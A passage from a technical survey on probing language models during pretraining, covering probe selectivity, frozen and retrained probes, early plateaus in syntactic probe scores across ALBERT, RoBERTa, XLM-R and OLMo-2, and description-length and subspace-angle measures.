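Li and Subramani tracked both measures in OLMo-2-7B from step 5,000 to step 734,000 and in Pythia-6.9B from step 1 to step 111,000. Their probes predicted a word's inflection, such as plural or past tense, and its lexeme, the base form that "walk" and "walked" share. For the control task, they gave each word form a random label.

Probe accuracy for inflection was high at the earliest checkpoints and improved only slightly. Selectivity for inflection rose quickly over the first few checkpoints and then stayed near its final level. For lexemes, accuracy was highest early and then declined, while selectivity gradually increased.

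Both patterns follow from the definition of selectivity:

$$\Delta\,\text{selectivity} = \Delta\,\text{accuracy} - \Delta\,\text{control accuracy}.$$

When selectivity rises while accuracy is nearly flat, control accuracy must have fallen. In the lexeme task, control accuracy fell even faster than accuracy. Pythia at step 1 is practically untrained, so its high inflection score must come mainly from the word forms, since inflection can be identified from most of them. Judging by accuracy alone, one would wrongly conclude that the model had already learned inflection.

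Li and Subramani interpret the rising selectivity as a refinement of linguistic information. This is plausible for inflection, because accuracy held up as the word forms became harder to identify. The lexeme results are weaker evidence, because lexeme selectivity was close to zero in most layers of the finished models, and the task has far more classes than inflection, which makes the two hard to compare. Selectivity alone does not show whether task accuracy or control accuracy changed, so a study should report control accuracy at every checkpoint.

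### Retrained and frozen probes

Most trajectories come from a probe retrained at every checkpoint. Its score shows whether a probe of the chosen kind can decode the label at that checkpoint, even if the model now encodes it differently. A frozen probe is trained at one checkpoint and applied unchanged to others, so its score shows whether the original decision rule still works.

Suppose that between two checkpoints every vector *h* is rotated to *Rh*. A linear probe with weights *A* can be replaced by one with weights *AR*<sup>⊤</sup>, and

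$$(A R^\top)(R h) = A h,$$

so a retrained probe can score exactly as before. The frozen probe computes *ARh* instead and may drop to chance, although no information has been lost.

Ravulapalli and Chadha compared frozen and retrained probes during post-training, the further training that follows pretraining. The frozen probe's accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714 and the retrained probe's from 0.864 to 0.792. The retrained probe's loss of 0.072 means that a classifier of its kind could decode less than before. The frozen probe lost another 0.078 because its weights no longer suited the new vectors. This gap could have arisen because the representation rotated or because the particular features the old probe relied on disappeared. The task was to match names with items, so the results don't measure syntactic information.

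A frozen probe's design also affects how well it transfers. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) trained probes on early checkpoints to predict benchmark performance. It scored them by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance. One design, trained on the checkpoint at step 200,000, still scored about 0.75 on the final checkpoint, while another fell from 0.67 to 0.56 on later checkpoints.

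A probe retrained at each checkpoint is better for finding when a label becomes decodable. A frozen probe, trained on the final checkpoint and applied to earlier ones, can show when the final encoding took shape. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues found that probes in different runs rely on almost unrelated directions, so frozen probes are of little use across seeds.

### Simple or powerful probes

Hewitt and Liang's results favour simple probes, while Pimentel and colleagues argue for the most accurate one available. In their view, probing should estimate the mutual information between the label *T* and the representation *R*:

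$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R).$$

*H*(*T*) is the uncertainty about the label before anyone looks at the vector, and *H*(*T* | *R*) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The second quantity is unknown, but the test loss of any probe *q*, its cross-entropy *H*<sub>q</sub>(*T* | *R*), is on average at least as large. Therefore

$$I(T;R) \ge H(T) - H_q(T \mid R).$$

Every probe underestimates the information in a representation, and the most accurate probe underestimates it least. On this account, a probe learning the task is no different from a representation encoding it.

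In the same framework, if every word in every sentence has a distinct vector, the vectors determine the sentence and so contain exactly as much information about its syntax as the sentence itself. Pimentel and colleagues prove this for BERT, but the argument doesn't require a trained model. Random parameters should also give distinct vectors. If so, the true mutual information would be the same from step 0 to the end of training, and any rise in probe performance across checkpoints would have to reflect how easily a limited probe with limited data can extract the information.

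Pimentel and colleagues accept that ease of extraction is worth measuring and call for a rigorous definition of it. Their own results illustrate why one is needed. BERT's vectors appeared to contain 0.13 bits less information about Turkish parts of speech than fastText's, which is impossible in theory and happened because the probes had finite training data. One response is to measure description length, which takes into account the probe's complexity as well as its errors.

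A powerful probe is better for finding when a model could first have used some information, while a simple probe with a fixed design is better for finding when that information becomes easy to read. Belinkov notes that simple and complex probes have often ranked representations in the same order, but that the order can reverse when they are ranked by selectivity. Running both kinds of probe at every checkpoint would show whether the measured timing depends on the choice of probe.

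### Testing syntactic probes on nonsense

A probe may also recover syntax from meaning. In "The chef cooked the soup", knowing what chefs and soups are is enough to guess the subject. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (Hall Maudslay and Cotterell, 2021) tested for this by training probes on ordinary English and evaluating them on "Jabberwocky" sentences, named after Lewis Carroll's poem. In these sentences, invented words with suitable endings replace real ones, but the correct trees stay the same.

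One of their probes learns distances as the structural probe does, but is trained directly on whether the resulting tree is correct. Its UUAS fell by an average of 15.4 points across BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, though BERT still led the strongest baseline by 20.4 points. For the structural probe, they measured the correlation between predicted and true distances. On this measure, BERT's lead over a baseline that ignored the words shrank by 53%, from 0.078 to 0.037, and GPT-2 fell below a baseline that linked neighbouring words.

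Hall Maudslay and Cotterell conclude that the probes rely partly on meaning, but they draw no conclusion about how much syntax the models encode. The probes had never been trained on nonsense, so the drop may reflect a weakness in the probes. The language model has also had no chance to learn how the invented words behave grammatically.

Arps and colleagues replaced words with real ones from similar grammatical contexts, to avoid unfamiliar words, and also trained probes on the altered text. With two thirds of the words replaced in both training and test sentences, accuracy on the smallest shared phrase fell from 84.4% to 73.7%. The random BERT's accuracy fell almost as much, so the lead over it shrank only from 26.5 points to 25.2. Some of the altered sentences were probably ungrammatical, which would also lower the scores.

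*Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks* (Arps, Kallmeyer and colleagues, 2023) added rules to keep nonsense sentences grammatical in five languages. Annotators accepted 78% of a small English sample, compared with 36% for an earlier method. Dependency probes again did worse on the nonsense sentences but kept most of their performance, and the drop was larger for left-to-right models than for masked ones. Together, these results suggest that meaning raises syntactic probe scores but doesn't fully explain them.

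All three studies used fully trained models. The same test would work at any checkpoint if each retrained probe were scored on both ordinary and nonsense sentences. If the score on ordinary sentences rose first, the early part of the curve could reflect word meanings more than syntax.

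## The early plateau in ALBERT, RoBERTa and later models

The clearest evidence for an early plateau comes from studies that retrained a linear probe at many checkpoints of a single run. Chiang, Huang and Lee (2020) did this with ALBERT in *Pretrained Language Model Embryology*. They trained their own 12-million-parameter model for one million steps on 16 gigabytes of text from Wikipedia and Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright books. They wanted to store 1,000 checkpoints, and ALBERT's shared parameters kept each one small. The run took eight days and cost about $700.

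### Probe scores in ALBERT

Chiang and colleagues probed for four kinds of information in OntoNotes 5.0, an annotated English corpus. Two of them, parts of speech and constituents, are syntactic. The other two, coreference (whether two expressions refer to the same thing) and semantic roles (such as who performed an action), are closer to meaning. Each probe was a linear classifier on the vectors of one layer, and it labeled a phrase using the average of the phrase's vectors. Because the researchers supplied the phrase boundaries, the constituent score measures whether a probe can distinguish types of phrase, such as noun phrases and prepositional phrases, but not whether it could find the phrases in a sentence.

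At layer 8 of 12, the scores for parts of speech and constituents rose very fast in the first 100,000 steps, then fluctuated without improving for the remaining 900,000. The score for semantic roles peaked at about step 150,000 and then declined slightly. Chiang and colleagues suggest that some of this information dwindled in particular layers as the model got better at its pretraining task. A probe on one layer cannot show whether the model lost the information or moved it to another layer.

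The change in probe scores over pretraining also depended on the layer. At the beginning, probes did worse on layers near the output than on those near the input. The later layers then improved sharply, overtook the earlier ones, and declined after reaching their best scores. ALBERT uses the same parameters in every layer, so these differences must come from how many times the model has applied them to the sentence.

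Chiang and colleagues chose linear probes, following Hewitt and Liang's work on selectivity, but did not report control-task scores for each checkpoint. Some of the early rise could therefore reflect vectors that identify words better, and a separate test confirms that ALBERT's output vectors were improving in this way. The researchers gave the model unmasked sentences and checked whether it could reconstruct the word at each position. ALBERT learned to reconstruct function words such as determiners and prepositions first, then verbs, adverbs, adjectives, nouns and proper nouns, in that order. It learned to predict masked words in a similar order, but more slowly and less accurately. The curves show each class's accuracy as a share of its final accuracy, so the order reflects how fast ALBERT learned each class, not how accurate it became.

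Word frequency explains part of this order. ALBERT learned to predict the 50th to 99th most common tokens sooner than rarer ones, but there was no clear difference between tokens ranked 300 to 349 and those ranked 1,550 to 1,599. Among verb forms, the third-person singular present ("walks") was the easiest to reconstruct and the present participle ("walking") the hardest. Chiang and colleagues report that this order matches the average frequency of the forms, although base forms had the highest total count in their test data.

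Scores on the same probing tasks also rose quickly and then levelled off or fell slightly in BERT and in ELECTRA, a model trained to detect words that another network has replaced. The fall was most visible in ELECTRA's layers near the output, possibly because of its different training task.

### RoBERTa and five packages of tests

For *Probing Across Time*, Liu, Wang and colleagues retrained RoBERTa-base for one million steps and tested it on a wider range of abilities. They saved 62 checkpoints, one every 20,000 steps and several more in the first 12,800 steps, and ran five published test suites on each. One suite, LKT, trains linear probes on a weighted sum of all layers for tasks such as part-of-speech tagging and finding dependency arcs. The other four use the model's own predictions instead of a trained probe. BLiMP tests grammar, LAMA tests facts and some common sense, CAT tests common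 sense, and oLMpics tests simple reasoning.

Liu and colleagues report that 97% of the improvement on the classifier probes came within the first 20% of updates, with little variation between tasks. However, they measure the step at which a score reaches 97% of its maximum, which is easier to reach than 97% of its improvement. For example, a score that starts at 60% and peaks at 95% reaches 97% of its maximum at 92.2%, after only 92% of its improvement.

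Twenty percent of this run is 200,000 steps. One pass through the 46 billion tokens of training text took 360,851 steps, which gives

$$\frac{46 \text{ billion}}{360{,}851} \approx 127{,}000 \text{ tokens per step},$$

so the probes had almost reached their best scores after about 25 billion tokens. The model was then a little over halfway through its first pass, and it had not yet gone over any of the text a second time.

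The plateau depends partly on using a linear probe. In a pilot experiment, MLP probes scored much higher than linear ones even on an untrained RoBERTa. Some of these scores were close to the highest at any checkpoint, so MLP scores would have had little room to rise during pretraining. Liu and colleagues concluded that MLP probes could not track what the model was learning.

RoBERTa's average on five BLiMP categories reached 97% of its best value at 36% of training, later than the classifier probes did. Irregular verb forms, determiner-noun agreement and subject-verb agreement took about as long as the probes or less, so the delay in the average must come from the other two categories, islands and filler-gap dependencies. A filler-gap dependency links a question word to the place where its phrase would normally appear, as in "Brett knew what many waiters find", where "what" is the object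 of "find". In this run, the model learned rules about the forms of nearby words sooner than restrictions on how far a question word can move.

Factual and commonsense knowledge took even longer to learn. On most of the LAMA and CAT tests, scores took more than half of pretraining to reach 97% of their maximum, and results varied much more between tests. Scores rose slowly but steadily on factual questions from SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia articles, and fluctuated or fell on two of the commonsense tests. There was no sign of learning on many of the reasoning tests. RoBERTa did no better than chance at comparing the sizes of objects. Its best score on a test that asks whether chickens always or never have horns came before any training, so a rule based on a share of the maximum would date that ability to step 0.

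Chiang and colleagues found that factual knowledge did not generally improve in ALBERT. For example, ALBERT correctly completed "Hamburg airport is named after" at step 200,000 but not at steps 100,000, 500,000 or one million. Liu and colleagues attribute the disagreement with their own results to the choice of tests. Chiang and colleagues used only part of a collection called T-REx, and RoBERTa's score on T-REx also levelled off quickly.

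### RoBERTa on other corpora

Liu and colleagues trained more RoBERTa models, each on 12 gigabytes of Wikipedia, news or stories, to test whether the order of learning depended on the training text. Linguistic scores rose before factual and commonsense scores on all three. The type of text affected final scores less for the classifier probes than for BLiMP. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because the probes also learn from their own annotated data. Factual knowledge depended most on the text, and the model learned it very slowly from stories.

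Liu and colleagues also found that increasing the Wikipedia text from 4 to 12 gigabytes made little difference to the final scores. A 36-gigabyte mixture of Wikipedia, news and stories led to faster learning and better scores in every package. They suggest that diversity may matter more than quantity, but the 36-gigabyte corpus was both larger and more varied than the others. A corpus of the same size with only one type of text would have separated the two explanations.

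### Whether downstream scores keep rising

Researchers often contrast the early plateau in probe scores with performance on downstream (practical) tasks, which supposedly keeps improving. They usually measure downstream performance by fine-tuning each checkpoint, which means training all its parameters further on labelled examples of the task.

For ALBERT, most of the evidence goes against this contrast. Chiang and colleagues fine-tuned a checkpoint every 50,000 steps on eight tasks from GLUE, a benchmark for understanding English. The average score was 80.23 at step 250,000 and never rose above 81.50 afterwards. The last three quarters of pretraining therefore added at most 1.27 points. Most tasks were already close to their final scores by step 250,000. The exceptions were MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and QNLI, which asks whether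 a sentence contains the answer to a question. A small change in an average can hide a larger one in a few tasks:

$$8 \times 1.27 = 10.16,$$

so if the whole gain had come from MNLI and QNLI, each would have risen by about five points. BERT and ELECTRA followed a similar course, with steep gains in the first 100,000 steps and slower ones later.

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned 14 RoBERTa checkpoints on eight benchmarks. The table compares them with the tests that left the model unchanged.

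| Test of RoBERTa | What the researchers trained | When it reached 97% of its best score |
|---|---|---|
| CoLA (judging whether a sentence is acceptable) | whole model | 16% of pretraining |
| Classifier probes | linear probe | 20% |
| SST-2 (positive or negative film reviews) | whole model | 32% |
| BLiMP | nothing | 36% |
| MNLI, WNLI, MRPC, SQuAD | whole model | after the linguistic tests, before the factual and commonsense ones |
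| LAMA and CAT | nothing | after 50% in most tests |
| ReCoRD, WSC | whole model | last of the eight benchmarks |

The claim that downstream ability keeps improving holds best for ReCoRD and WSC. In ReCoRD, the model fills in a missing name in a news story. In WSC, it uses common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. WSC took longer to level off than any of the five test packages. The claim fails for SST-2 and for CoLA, which levelled off slightly before the classifier probes.

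On MNLI, ALBERT's score kept improving after step 250,000, while RoBERTa's fell towards the end of pretraining. Liu and colleagues used the same fine-tuning settings for every checkpoint on a given task, which may have suited some checkpoints better than others. The form of a task can also affect how early a model nears its best score. WNLI recasts the problems in WSC as questions about whether one sentence follows from another, but RoBERTa reached 97% of its best score on WNLI well before it did on WSC.

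Fine-tuning can also hide changes during pretraining, because it can supply information that an early checkpoint lacks. Using frozen linear probes on MultiBERTs, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues found small late gains in sentiment and natural language inference, even though fine-tuned RoBERTa levelled off on sentiment fairly early. Tests without fine-tuning can show much later gains. *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* (2026) tested 19 checkpoints of Pythia-12B on the form and meaning of constructions such as "let alone". Accuracy on BLiMP levelled off well before the model scored above chance on the meaning of these constructions.

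### A multilingual model

Blevins, Gonen and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *Analyzing the Mono- and Cross-Lingual Pretraining Dynamics of Multilingual Language Models*, looked for the same plateau in languages other than English. They retrained XLM-R, a masked language model covering about 100 languages, for 1.5 million steps and saved 39 checkpoints. At each checkpoint, they froze the model and trained linear probes on its final layer. They probed for parts of speech and dependencies in 44 languages, and for natural language inference in 15.

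One dependency probe predicted whether an arc linked two given words. In every language, its accuracy reached at least 98% of its best value by step 20,000. This task is easier than choosing a word's head from the whole sentence, so the result is weaker evidence of early syntactic learning than an early plateau in UAS would be. For natural language inference, most languages passed the 98% mark only after step 100,000. In 12 of the 13 languages tested on all the tasks, part-of-speech tagging and arc prediction came first, usually within one checkpoint of each other, followed by naming the type of relation and then inference.

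The plateaus in the three models look far apart when measured as a share of training, but they are closer when measured by the number of text sequences processed (steps multiplied by batch size).

| Model | Result | Steps | Share of the run | Sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT | tag and constituent scores stop rising | 100,000 | 10% | 51.2 million |
| RoBERTa | classifier probes reach 97% of their best score | 200,000 | 20% | 51.2 million |
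| XLM-R | arc prediction reaches 98% of its best score | 20,000 | 1.3% | 20.5 million |

The exact match between ALBERT and RoBERTa is a coincidence, because the studies used different tasks and criteria, and sequences vary in length. But the table shows why a statement such as "syntax is learned in the first 10% of training" does not carry over from one model to another, since training for twice as long can halve that percentage.

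Blevins and colleagues also found that, for many languages, probe scores on the final layer fell later in training, even though XLM-R kept getting better at predicting text in every language. They therefore probed all the layers for a few languages. The best inner layer beat the final one by an average of 7.59 points at naming dependency relations, and the information shifted towards lower layers as training went on. Probe scores for ALBERT's later layers had also declined after an early peak.

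Transfer between languages took much longer to learn. To measure it, Blevins and colleagues trained a probe on one language and tested it on another, which works only if the model encodes the property similarly in both. On average, language pairs reached 98% of their best transfer score at step 115,000 for arc prediction and step 200,000 for parts of speech. The encodings of different languages were evidently still changing relative to one another long after the scores within each language had nearly levelled off.

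### More text in place of more steps

A related question is how much text a model needs to reach the plateau. In *How much pretraining data do language models need to learn syntax?*, Pérez-Mayos, Ballesteros and Wanner (2021) applied Hewitt and Manning's structural probe to 12 finished RoBERTa models, three for each of four amounts of pretraining text. They also fine-tuned the models for tagging and parsing, and scored parsing by labelled attachment score (LAS), the share of words assigned both the correct head and the correct relation type. The table gives the average for each group of three.

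| Words of training text | Links found by the probe (UUAS, %) | Sentence roots found by the probe (%) | Tagging accuracy after fine-tuning (%) | LAS after fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 56.2 | 57.0 | 91.7 | 65.5 |
| 10 million | 61.2 | 69.4 | 94.4 | 79.9 |
| 100 million | 69.3 | 80.8 | 95.5 | 84.0 |
| 1 billion | 73.6 | 84.2 | 96.0 | 85.7 |

The structural probe was still improving at a billion words, the largest amount in the table, which is compatible with the early plateau. The RoBERTa model in *Probing Across Time* processed a billion tokens in about 7,800 steps, less than 1% of its run, and had processed far more text by the time its probe scores levelled off.

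The rows describe separate models, though, rather than checkpoints of one run. Each model completed its own training schedule, and a model with little text can go over it many times. The one-million-word models in the first row were also smaller, with 45 million parameters and 6 layers instead of 125 million and 12. Pérez-Mayos and colleagues write that they probed layer 7 of every model, which is possible for the six-layer models only if they counted the input vectors as the first layer.

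Models pretrained on the same amount of data could differ more from each other than the averages for different amounts did. UUAS for the three models trained on a billion words ranged from 70.8% to 77.2%, a spread of 6.5 points, while the average gain from 100 million to a billion words was only 4.4 points. Pérez-Mayos and colleagues attribute the spread to the different settings used in the models' training runs.

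More text did not always improve grammatical behaviour either. Pérez-Mayos and colleagues tested the models on six groups of constructions in SyntaxGym, which measures whether a model's probabilities follow grammatical rules. The models trained on a billion words did best in only three groups, and one model trained on 100 million words had a higher overall average than any billion-word model. The billion-word models were surprisingly weak at recognising that a sentence beginning with a word such as "because" needs a second clause. Structural probe scores therefore rose more consistently with the amount of text than SyntaxGym scores did.

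### Parsing with OLMo-2 in 33 languages

Matsuda and Asahara (2026) provide the most detailed recent curves in *Probing the Dynamics of Syntactic Ability Acquisition Throughout LLM Pretraining*. They tested 24 checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, a left-to-right model, on Universal Dependencies treebanks for 33 languages. For each sentence, the model had to write a table giving each word's part of speech, head and dependency relation.

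They call the method LoRA probing, but it is a form of fine-tuning. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves the original weights *W* fixed and adds a product of two small matrices, *A* and *B*, which it trains:

$$y = Wx + BAx.$$

Because these additions sit inside the model, later layers receive different vectors from those the checkpoint alone would produce. The curves therefore show how well a checkpoint can parse after some further training, and a frozen representation might give lower scores. The additions had 20 million trainable parameters, more than 500 times as many as the part-of-speech probe on ALBERT. *Assessment of Pre-Trained Models Across Languages and Grammars* (2023) shows that parsers built on frozen models recovered dependency structure, but fine-tuning the whole model improved the results significantly.

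The results for Czech suggest that fine-tuning contributes a lot to these scores. OLMo-2's pretraining text was almost entirely English, yet after fine-tuning on a Czech treebank of over a million words, the finished model reached an LAS of 92.1% on Czech, nearly equal to its 92.4% on English. Pretraining still made a difference, since with the same Lithuanian training data, the multilingual model gemma-2-9b scored 84.9% and OLMo-2 scored 64.9%.

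Within the first 1,000 to 2,000 steps, or roughly 4 to 8 billion tokens, the fine-tuned checkpoints could reliably reproduce the table format in all 33 languages. In English, they learned auxiliaries, conjunctions, determiners and pronouns first, then verbs, then nouns, adjectives and adverbs, with proper nouns among the last. ALBERT also learned function words first and proper nouns late, although Chiang and colleagues measured how well it recovered the words themselves, not their tags. Among the English relations, subjects and simple modifiers came early, then objects, and then most kinds of subordinate clause.

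Indirect objects ("her" in "gave her a book") and clausal subjects ("what she said" in "what she said surprised me") appeared late and fluctuated in most languages. Matsuda and Asahara attribute this to scarce data, inconsistent annotation and the inherent difficulty of the constructions. Their counts suggest that scarcity explains much of it. The English test set has only 25 clausal subjects, so missing one more lowers recall by four points. They describe indirect objects as unstable in 30 of the 33 languages, but nine of the test sets contain none. The three languages with stable curves, Bulgarian, Latvian and Russian, have 336, 874 and 1,425 test examples. Scarcity cannot be the whole explanation, though. Polish, the main exception, has an unstable curve despite 673 examples in the test set and 5,311 in the training data.

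## Measuring description length after accuracy stops rising

A representation can keep changing after probe accuracy has levelled off. Accuracy measures how many labels a probe gets right, but not how much annotated data it needed or how complicated a rule it learned. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, combined the probe's errors and the effort of training it in a single number, the codelength. The codelength is the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the representations. If the labels follow a simple pattern in the representations, sending them takes fewer bits.

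### Data cost and probe cost

Voita and Titov describe the task with two people, Alice and Bob. Both have the vectors *x*<sub>1</sub> to *x*<sub>n</sub>, but only Alice has the labels *y*<sub>1</sub> to *y*<sub>n</sub>. With *K* possible labels and no probe, Alice needs log<sub>2</sub> *K* bits for each label, or *n* log<sub>2</sub> *K* in total. This is the uniform code. If she and Bob shared a trained probe, she could use shorter codes for labels with a high predicted probability. A label with probability *p* costs −log<sub>2</sub> *p* bits, so a probability of 0.9 costs about 0.15 bits and a probability of 0.1 costs 3.3. The sum over all labels is the data cost:

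$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i).$$

This is the probe's usual training loss, expressed in bits. But Bob has no trained probe, so Alice has to convey the probe as well. Without that requirement, a probe that had memorised every label would bring the cost close to zero. Therefore

$$\text{codelength} = \text{data cost} + \text{probe cost}.$$

As an invented example, take 1,000 tokens with four possible labels, for which the uniform code needs 2,000 bits. With vectors from the random model at step 0, the codelength is 1,600 bits. Two later checkpoints have the following costs in bits:

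| Checkpoint | Probe accuracy | Data cost | Probe cost | Codelength | Ratio to the random model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 95% | 300 | 500 | 800 | 800 / 1,600 = 0.50 |
| Later | 95% | 300 | 200 | 500 | 500 / 1,600 = 0.31 |

An accuracy curve would be flat between these checkpoints, but the ratio falls because a simpler probe now reaches the same accuracy. Some studies compare codelengths with the uniform code instead. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) divides the uniform codelength by the measured one, so higher values are better. This would give 2.5 for the early checkpoint and 4 for the later one.

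### The variational code

In the variational code, Alice sends the probe's weights explicitly. She and Bob first agree on a prior *γ*, which is a probability distribution over possible weights. Training then produces a distribution *β* over the weights instead of a single value for each, and the codelength is

$$L_{\text{var}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \beta}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)\right] + \mathrm{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \gamma).$$

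The first term is the average codelength of the data under probes drawn from *β*. The second is the codelength of the probe, a Kullback-Leibler divergence that measures how far *β* has moved from the prior. A weight that can vary widely without harming the predictions needs little precision, so it takes few bits to encode. Researchers train the probe to minimise the whole expression, and its final value is the total codelength.

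Voita and Titov chose a prior that favours weights near zero, which removed most of the probe's units during training. The probe started with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. After it was trained to predict part-of-speech labels from ELMo's first layer, only 55 units remained in one layer and 35 in the other.

### The online code

With the online code, Alice never sends any weights. She and Bob agree on the probe's design, random seed and training procedure, and she sends a small first block of labels with the uniform code. Each of them trains the same probe on that block, and Alice uses it to encode the next block. They then retrain on all the labels sent so far and continue. With *b* for the number of labels in the first block, and *q*<sub>k</sub> for the latest probe when Alice sends label *k*, the codelength is

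$$L_{\text{online}} = b \log_2 K + \sum_{k=b+1}^{n} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_k(y_k \mid x_k)}.$$

Voita and Titov ended the first block at 0.1% of the data and roughly doubled the total each time, so a probe trained on half the data encodes the other half. The invented example could work out as follows with three blocks:

| Labels sent | Early checkpoint (bits) | Later checkpoint (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| First 50, uniform code | 50 × 2 = 100 | 50 × 2 = 100 |
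| Next 150, probe trained on 50 | 150 × 1.6 = 240 | 150 × 0.64 = 96 |
| Last 800, probe trained on 200 | 800 × 0.575 = 460 | 800 × 0.38 = 304 |
| Total | 800 | 500 |

At the later checkpoint, 50 examples are enough to predict the next labels fairly well. Voita and Titov estimate the probe's codelength by subtracting the codelength of the labels, under a probe trained on all of them, from the total codelength. If the labels take 300 bits at both checkpoints, the estimates are again 500 and 200 bits.

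The online code includes the probe's description length only implicitly. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) points out that the code has no explicit penalty for complexity and that its length depends on the learning algorithm. A theorem in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) supports subtracting the data's share from the total code length. Apart from one further term, the remainder is at least as large as the description length of the trained parameters.

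### How far the two codes agree

Voita and Titov compared ELMo with a version that kept its trained word vectors but had random weights above them. The table gives their results for the first layer above the word vectors, with codelengths in thousands of bits.

| Task | Accuracy, trained / random (%) | Variational code, trained / random | Online code, trained / random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 97.8 / 95.7 | 209 / 273 | 192 / 294 |
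| Constituents | 86.4 / 77.6 | 603 / 877 | 570 / 1,081 |
| Dependency relations | 94.0 / 90.3 | 80 / 103 | 74 / 106 |

For parts of speech, where accuracy differs by 2.1 points, the trained model's variational codelength is 23% shorter and its online codelength is 35% shorter. Ratios from the two codes aren't comparable with each other. For coreference in the second layer, even the direction of the difference changed with the code. The variational code was slightly longer for the trained model (56.8 against 54.3), while the online code was clearly shorter (55 against 65).

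*The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018) had earlier found a larger disagreement between variational and online codes, with variational codes compressing image data poorly compared with online ones. Voita and Titov suggest that the particular variational method used there caused this.

They also report that codelength is less sensitive than accuracy to the probe's settings. When they reran the part-of-speech experiment with different random seeds for the probe, accuracy was sometimes higher for ELMo's first layer and sometimes for its second, but codelength was always shorter for the first. Codelength also distinguished real tags from the random tags of a control task under all ten probe designs they tried. However, the difference between real and random tags is large, and neighbouring checkpoints may differ much less.

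The probe codelength is hard to interpret without the data codelength. In *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?*, Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues (2020) computed online codes for untrained RoBERTa models and for ones pretrained on between one million and about 30 billion words. The untrained models generally had the lowest probe codelength, because the probe learned almost nothing from them and so took little to encode. With more pretraining text, the data codelength fell steadily. The probe codelength also eventually fell on many tasks, but not all, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that they needed more evidence to say that the features had become more accessible. The total codelength for syntactic tasks fell early, just as accuracy had risen early. Most of the reduction across all tasks came with fewer than 100 million words.

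### Nine tasks across MultiBERTs

Müller-Eberstein and colleagues applied the variational code to 290 checkpoints, 58 from each of five MultiBERTs runs. Half came from the official release and half from the early training they had repeated. They used a separate probe for each of nine tasks at each checkpoint, 2,610 in total. Each probe was linear and took a weighted sum of all the layers, including the input vectors. They scored the probes by macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of all classes, so rare labels count as much as common ones.

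The steep rise between steps 1,000 and 10,000 appeared in every task except question answering, where a linear probe barely beat the baseline. After step 10,000, the results differed by task.

| Task | Course of the F1 score after the steep rise |
|---|---|
| Parts of speech, topic | above 90% of the final score within 10,000 steps |
| Semantic tags | similar, but more variable because of many small classes |
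| Dependency relations, coreference | slow rise until about step 100,000 |
| Named entities | still rising after step 100,000 |
| Sentiment, natural language inference | a second, small rise after step 100,000 |
| Question answering | some improvement after step 100,000, mostly near the 50% baseline |

The dependency task is easier than parsing because the probe only labels each word's relation to its head, such as "subject" for "keys", and doesn't have to identify the head. The probe's convergence near step 100,000 therefore doesn't show when a probe could recover whole trees.

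At step 0 the probes already scored above 60% on parts of speech and coreference, probably by memorising words. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues therefore divided each codelength by the codelength at step 0, as in the invented example. The ratio also showed the steep phase, and it continued to fall afterwards. The codelength of part-of-speech labels kept falling after step 10,000, although F1 had converged. Coreference, question answering and inference also improved more in codelength than in F1.

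Müller-Eberstein and colleagues take this as evidence that the representations keep improving after performance levels off. But the ratio counts both the bits needed to encode the labels and the bits needed to encode the probe, so its fall doesn't show which of them shrank. F1 depends only on which label has the highest probability. If the probability of a correct label rises from 0.6 to 0.9, F1 stays the same, but the number of bits needed to encode that label falls from 0.74 to 0.15. Continued compression could come from more confident predictions, a simpler probe or both. Plotting the two bit counts separately would distinguish these cases. Late compression also doesn't occur in every model. Using the same method, van der Wal and colleagues found that codelength ratios in Pythia were stable from about step 10,000.

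BERT's training loss began to fall after about 100 steps, much earlier than the codelengths did. Between those two points, BERT got better at predicting masked words, but grammatical labels did not become noticeably easier to extract.

### Subspace angles

A linear probe also picks out a region of the representation space. In BERT-base, a probe for *c* classes is a matrix with 768 rows, one for each number in a vector, and *c* columns. Each column is a direction, and together the columns span a subspace, the part of the space that the probe relies on. Subspace angles measure how far two such subspaces, *A* and *B*, point in different directions. The first step is to find perpendicular unit vectors that span each subspace and put them in the columns of *Q*<sub>A</sub> and *Q*<sub>B</sub>. Then

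$$M = Q_A^\top Q_B, \qquad \text{angle}_i = \arccos(s_i),$$

where *s*<sub>i</sub> are the singular values of *M*, which here lie between 0 and 1. If each subspace is a single line, *M* is one number, and the result is the ordinary angle between the two lines. The lengths of the probe's weight vectors make no difference, nor does the choice of *Q*<sub>A</sub> and *Q*<sub>B</sub>.

Müller-Eberstein and colleagues measured the angles between probes for the same task at neighbouring checkpoints. After the large shift around step 100, the angles were smaller until about step 1,000. They then stayed near 45° through the steep phase and ended between 5° and 20°. The gaps between checkpoints grow from 1,000 steps in the steep phase to 100,000 near the end, so the change per step fell by much more than the angles did.

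The angles show that the probe's directions keep moving while F1 is flat, but not whether the representation is getting better, since rotating the whole space moves every probe's subspace without making any label easier or harder to extract. Part of each angle may also come from training a new probe at every checkpoint. Comparing two probes trained separately on the same checkpoint would give an estimate of that part.

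Researchers can also use the angles between subspaces to compare tasks, even when the tasks' annotated sentences differ. The part-of-speech and dependency subspaces were highly similar. They already overlapped at step 0, before the model had learned anything, so some of the overlap probably arises because both probes identify the same words. The overlap grew between steps 10,000 and 100,000, then shrank towards the end of training as the subspaces for different tasks moved apart.

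### Shifts between layers

To follow the information through the layers, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues used the probe's layer weights *α*<sub>i</sub>, which add up to 1. Their average depth is the centre of gravity:

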